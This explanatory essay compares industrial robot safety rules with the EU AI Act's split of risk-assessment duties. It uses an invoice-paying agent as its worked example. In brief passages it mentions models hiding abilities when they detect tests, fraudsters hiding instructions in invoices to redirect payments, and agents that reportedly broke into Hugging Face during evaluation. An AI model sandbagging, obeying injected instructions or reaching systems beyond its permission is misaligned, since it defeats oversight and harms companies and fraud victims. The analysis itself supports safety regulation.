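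This problem affects the candidates differently. A test of whether a model evades monitoring, one of Kaplan's replacements for loss, is vulnerable because a model might hide its abilities when it detects signs of a test. A loss measurement is much less vulnerable because it scores the model's predictions on a fixed text and doesn't depend on how the model acts in a staged situation. The company is therefore more likely than the model to manipulate the result. Access limits, provided they hold, don't require anyone to predict the model's behaviour.

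Tests can also miss problems simply because they don't cover every behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first released a model that could work for long periods to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that the tests before release had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour.

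Robot integrators face a milder version of this, since DGUV accepts their measurements only for the installation as tested. They usually know when someone has changed the tool or the program, but each new request to a general-purpose model may be a task nobody has tested.

### Is a provisional number better than none?

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections to a perplexity limit but would still welcome one. They argue that a specific number gives companies a baseline to improve as people discover loopholes, and that outside experts would probably notice the worst cheating. A third party could fairly easily build a shared test set to make companies' results comparable. Mowshowitz doesn't think comparability is essential at first, because the trend within one company's models is already useful.

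Experience with robots gives this view some support. Some of the German insurers' provisional limits from 2009 proved too lenient or too strict, but in the meantime they gave integrators something to measure against and researchers specific figures to check.

The case against numeric limits is that a wrong number can do harm, because a company below the limit can cite it as evidence of safety and a regulator may look no further. Larsen and colleagues also worry about an "overhang". While a limit holds, researchers keep discovering better training methods that their companies can't fully use. If the limit lapses, or someone breaks it, capability could jump. They think the extra time would probably be worth this risk, but they would prefer to limit progress in algorithms as well.

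Mistakes in setting limits are also easier to notice with robots. If a force limit is too high, workers get bruises and complain, and the committee can lower it (although the 2025 edition kept the chest limit that the Magdeburg tests had called into question). There may be no such warning before a serious incident if a limit on an AI model is too high. A provisional number is therefore safer as a trigger for closer checks than as permission to skip them. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations that covers some harmless start-ups makes them spend time and money, but a perplexity limit that exempted a model like o3 from further testing could miss the capabilities it was meant to control.

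Any such number would also need frequent review, but ISO allows up to five years before the first review of a new standard. At the rate Cotra and colleagues estimated for 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, less time than two of ISO's twelve-week ballots take.

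## Who assesses the risk when the product is a general-purpose model

A robot integrator knows the tool, the task and the workplace before assessing the risk, but the developer of a language model sells it before anyone has chosen them. The EU's AI Act nevertheless divides the work of assessing risk much as machinery law does, among the company that makes the general-purpose component, the company that builds it into a product and the organisation that uses the product.

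### Three roles in two supply chains

Under the EU's Machinery Directive, a robot arm without a tool is "partly completed machinery". Its manufacturer certifies functions such as the stop and the speed limit but can't declare the arm a safe machine. According to DGUV, the manufacturer supplies a "declaration of incorporation" instead, because an integrator will complete the machine. The integrator assesses the finished application, signs the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must also put its own name and address on the machine, since the robot manufacturer's nameplate isn't enough.

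In Germany the employer then has to assess the workplace, including whether a trapped worker could get free, whether a second person might be nearby, and whether working beside the robot causes mental strain. DGUV recommends inspecting the installation every year.

The AI Act has three similar roles. It calls both the model's developer and the system's builder "providers", and the organisation that uses the system a "deployer".

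| Role | Robots | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the general part | Manufacturer certifies the arm's functions | Developer documents the model and informs builders |
| Builder of the product | Integrator assesses the application and declares conformity | Builder of a high-risk system manages its risks and declares conformity |
| User of the product | Employer assesses the workplace, trains staff and inspects the machine | Deployer of a high-risk system follows the instructions, oversees it and keeps logs |

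*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer to give builders enough information for a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If the model is capable enough to pose systemic risks, the developer must also evaluate and reduce those risks.

The builder of a high-risk system must make sure the system meets the Act's requirements and must put its own name on it, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the legal text. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties, which include assigning trained people with the authority to oversee the system, keeping its logs for at least six months, and suspending its use if it may be dangerous. An employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

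Despite this resemblance, machinery law and the AI Act differ greatly. Machinery law requires a risk assessment for every machine, whereas most of the AI Act's duties for builders and deployers cover only high-risk systems. None of those duties apply before December 2027.

### A knife and a bank account

Suppose an integrator fits a light robot arm with a knife for opening cardboard boxes. The arm never presses with more than 50 newtons, which is below every force limit for the body, and the manufacturer's certificate is still accurate. But if the blade presses on one square millimetre of a worker's hand with that force, the pressure is 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, about 26 times the clamping limit for the more sensitive site on the back of the hand.

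The integrator would assess this hazard for each task, such as reaching in to straighten a box. The injury could be serious, and workers would reach in often. The integrator could replace the knife with a tool that tears the tape, or use a blade that stays inside a housing until it presses on cardboard. If the blade has to stay exposed, a light curtain could stop the arm before a hand reaches the blade. The employer would train the workers, but training could only supplement these measures.

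Suppose a builder gives a language model access to a company's email and bank account so that it can pay suppliers' invoices. Even a year of answering customers' questions without harming anyone would not show that the model is safe in this job, just as the arm's record before it had a knife did not show that it was safe with one. The model could pay an invoice twice, pay a forged one, or follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice.

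The builder can use the same procedure as the integrator. Severity depends on the size of the payment, exposure on the number of invoices, and the chance of avoiding harm on whether the bank can reverse a payment. As a design measure, the builder could let the model pay only approved suppliers and prevent it from changing their account numbers. As a safeguard, separate software could limit each payment to €1,000 and the daily total to €5,000, and hold any payment that would exceed either limit for an employee to approve. Training that employee to spot forged invoices would come last.

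Like a safety-rated speed limit, the daily limit caps the harm at €5,000 a day, provided the model can't bypass it. The frequency of losses is harder to estimate. If one invoice in a thousand goes wrong by chance and 2,000 arrive each month, the company can expect about two errors a month, but a fraudster who finds a wording that works can send it again every day.

Paying suppliers probably isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to do this assessment. Using the same model to rank job applicants would be high-risk. The integrator of the box-opening robot has to assess the robot's risks whether or not its use is high-risk.

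### Uses nobody can list

The integrator can list a robot application's tasks because there are only a few. A developer can only describe a general-purpose model's uses broadly, and the next company in the chain may not know much more. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, a general assistant built on OpenAI's GPT model. Microsoft can't know everything its customers will use Copilot for.

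If a customer turns such an assistant into a tool for screening job applicants, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the builder's duties, just as a workshop that bolts a gripper onto a robot arm becomes an integrator. The European Commission's *Article 25* contains a rule, amended in July 2026, that requires the original provider to give the customer technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing.

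The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier should be able to rule out uses it never designed for. But a customer who ignores or overlooks the statement has an integrator's responsibilities without a right to the documents needed to carry them out. Schnurr wants a similar exclusion for companies that supply components, but not for those that advertise their products for high-risk uses or knowingly accept such uses.

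Agents make the chain longer. Schnurr describes a financial adviser agent that coordinates four others, one each for analysing data, analysing trades, executing trades and evaluating risk. Together, they may behave in ways that none of them does alone. A robot integrator normally knows who made the gripper, but an agent may choose a web service while it is working. Its builder then can't name that supplier in advance, and the supplier may never learn that a high-risk system is using its service.

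### What the builder can't see

Most builders have no access to a model's internal workings, but that alone doesn't prevent them from assessing the risk. Robot integrators don't normally read the controller's source code either. They rely on figures such as how far the arm travels before it stops and how often a safety function fails dangerously.

The AI Act doesn't require developers to give builders comparable figures. *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum content of their documentation, which includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include error rates or test results, and a builder can't work out from the listed items how often the model will pay a forged invoice. The general duty to explain the model's limitations might cover some of this, but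 the developer decides how precise to be.

The builder of a high-risk system can get more through a contract. Article 25 requires the builder and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs, and since July the text has explicitly included suppliers of AI models. But a builder that bought the model through a cloud company may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr therefore recommends that each supplier pass information to its own customer under their existing contract. This is more practical than asking every builder to trace every supplier, but any company in the chain could delay or omit something.

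Builders of high-risk systems must also retain the logs they control, but Schnurr notes that they typically can't see the logs of a model they use over the internet. After a failure, a builder may know what it sent to the model and what came back, but not what happened in between.

A builder that thinks a developer has broken the rules can complain to the Commission (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The builder has to give its name, which may deter a small company that depends on the developer.

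Supervision is also divided. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and usually the systems that the same corporate group builds on them. National authorities supervise most other systems. If an independent builder's product fails because of a flaw in the model, one authority is responsible for the product and another for the model.

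### When the model changes

After a change, robot owners have to repeat their contact measurements, and software that protects people needs a new review. The American company Veo Robotics sold a system that slows or stops conventional robots when people come near. *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* (Contreras, 2023) reports its chief executive, Patrick Sobalvarro, as saying that certification had taken 35 engineers another two years. After that, the testing company TÜV Rheinland had to review every change to the software.

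A builder could rerun its tests after every change to a model. Suppose it tries 1,000 sample invoices and the model handles them all correctly. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the true error rate is still about 0.3 per cent, or six errors in a month with 2,000 invoices. To show at the same confidence that the rate was below one error per million invoices, the builder would need about three million samples without an error. It might be able to afford to run that many, but it couldn't be sure they included tricks fraudsters hadn't yet invented.

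The builder also has to know when the model changes. A robot controller's identifying code shows whether its safety settings have been altered, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers may be able to change it without any action by the builder. Schnurr recommends that suppliers announce relevant changes without waiting for a request, since a builder can't ask about an update it doesn't know exists.

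A builder who downloads an open-source model can test one copy and keep using it, which avoids surprise updates. But unless the model poses systemic risks, the Act exempts its developer from the duty to document it for builders, so the builder may get very little information about it.

Somebody may also fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised data) before it reaches the builder. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group from developers, integrators and deployers. The developer's test results may no longer hold for the altered model. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

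### Harms beyond one installation

An arm bolted to the floor can hit only people within its reach, so an integrator who protects everyone in that area has dealt with the hazard. A flaw in a model can affect every product built on it. Suppose 10,000 companies use the payments system and each has accepted a possible loss of €5,000 a day. A fraudster who finds one wording that works everywhere could take €50 million in a day, even though no company had assessed a loss above €5,000. A faulty robot controller can also affect thousands of factories, but accidental faults normally appear at different times.

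Some dangers come from the model's abilities, whatever product it is in. A person who wants help making a biological weapon might ask an ordinary chatbot. The builder of a cooking assistant could block such questions, but the person could then try another product that uses the same model.

Harm can also happen before there is a finished product. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was still evaluating them. An assessment of the finished application would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

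The AI Act may not help much at that stage. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it doesn't apply to research and testing before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but it is harder to defend for agents that can reach other companies' computers during a test.

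### Application or model?

The new robot standard is based on the view that safe collaboration depends on the whole application, not just the robot arm. Carole Franklin of A3 expressed this view to Contreras, and John Jakomin of Slip Robotics expressed it to Manufacturing Dive.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act similarly sorted AI systems by risk. The Council and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. According to European Parliament Research, the Act now regulates systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities.

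Schnurr defends part of the application view, arguing that duties designed for high-risk uses shouldn't spread to every company whose software ends up in such a system. If suppliers find the demands excessive or unclear, they may refuse to serve fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. The project behind the paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and large suppliers would benefit from narrower duties. But the concern is reasonable, because a web search company can't assess every agent that sends it a query.

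Others want some risks handled at the level of the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are expected to manage systemic risks and, as a report published by the European Commission explains, to describe in their safety frameworks who is responsible for what. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed capability limits that would apply to a model in any product. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI about perplexity but also wants to measure the model itself.

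In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) think that AI systems with physical bodies need safety measures for the model, the application and the organisation. They consider current robot rules unsuitable for highly autonomous machines that keep learning, because the rules rely on test results remaining valid.

The two sides are partly talking about different risks. A builder can limit the payments a model makes, whoever developed the model, and is better placed to do so than a developer who has never seen the company's accounts. But the builder can do almost nothing about a person who takes a dangerous question to another product. Developers have to deal with that risk, because they can change the model or restrict who uses it.

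Robot standards also set requirements for the arm, as well as for the application. Part 1 of ISO 10218 requires the arm to have more than 20 safety functions, and an integrator would find it hard to build a safe application around an arm that didn't reliably stop.

### What the developer would have to pass on

A builder's assessment would work only if the developer supplied some of what a robot integrator already gets. The table compares the two cases and gives the current position under the AI Act.

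| What a robot integrator has | What a builder would need | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's force and stopping distance | Error rates for each kind of task, with the test conditions | Not in the minimum documentation |
| The reliability of each safety function | How often the model's safeguards fail, including under attack | Not in the minimum documentation |
| Warnings about foreseeable misuse | Known failure modes and what triggers them | Required if somebody turns an AI system into a high-risk one, unless its provider has ruled this out |
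| A code that changes with the safety settings | An exact version number and notice of changes | Developers must keep their documentation up to date |
| The arm itself, to measure on site | A fixed version to test, and access to logs | A matter for the contract if the system is high-risk |

The builder would need separate error rates for different kinds of input, not just an average. A model might read typed English invoices almost perfectly but make many mistakes with handwritten Polish ones. Schnurr's list of useful information includes how performance varies between uses and over time, and what can make it worse.

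Schnurr also wants suppliers to report serious incidents in other products that use the same component. If a hidden instruction has fooled one company's payments system, the other 9,999 companies need to know quickly. But publishing the instruction's exact wording would help fraudsters, and developers have trade secrets to protect. Schnurr suggests giving the most sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted third party, which could check whether the supplier had dealt with the problem. The Act doesn't currently provide for sending the information to a regulator instead of the builder, so this would need official guidance.

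These proposals concern high-risk systems. The builder of the payments system would be entitled to the model's general documentation, but would have to negotiate for error rates, incident reports and notice of changes.
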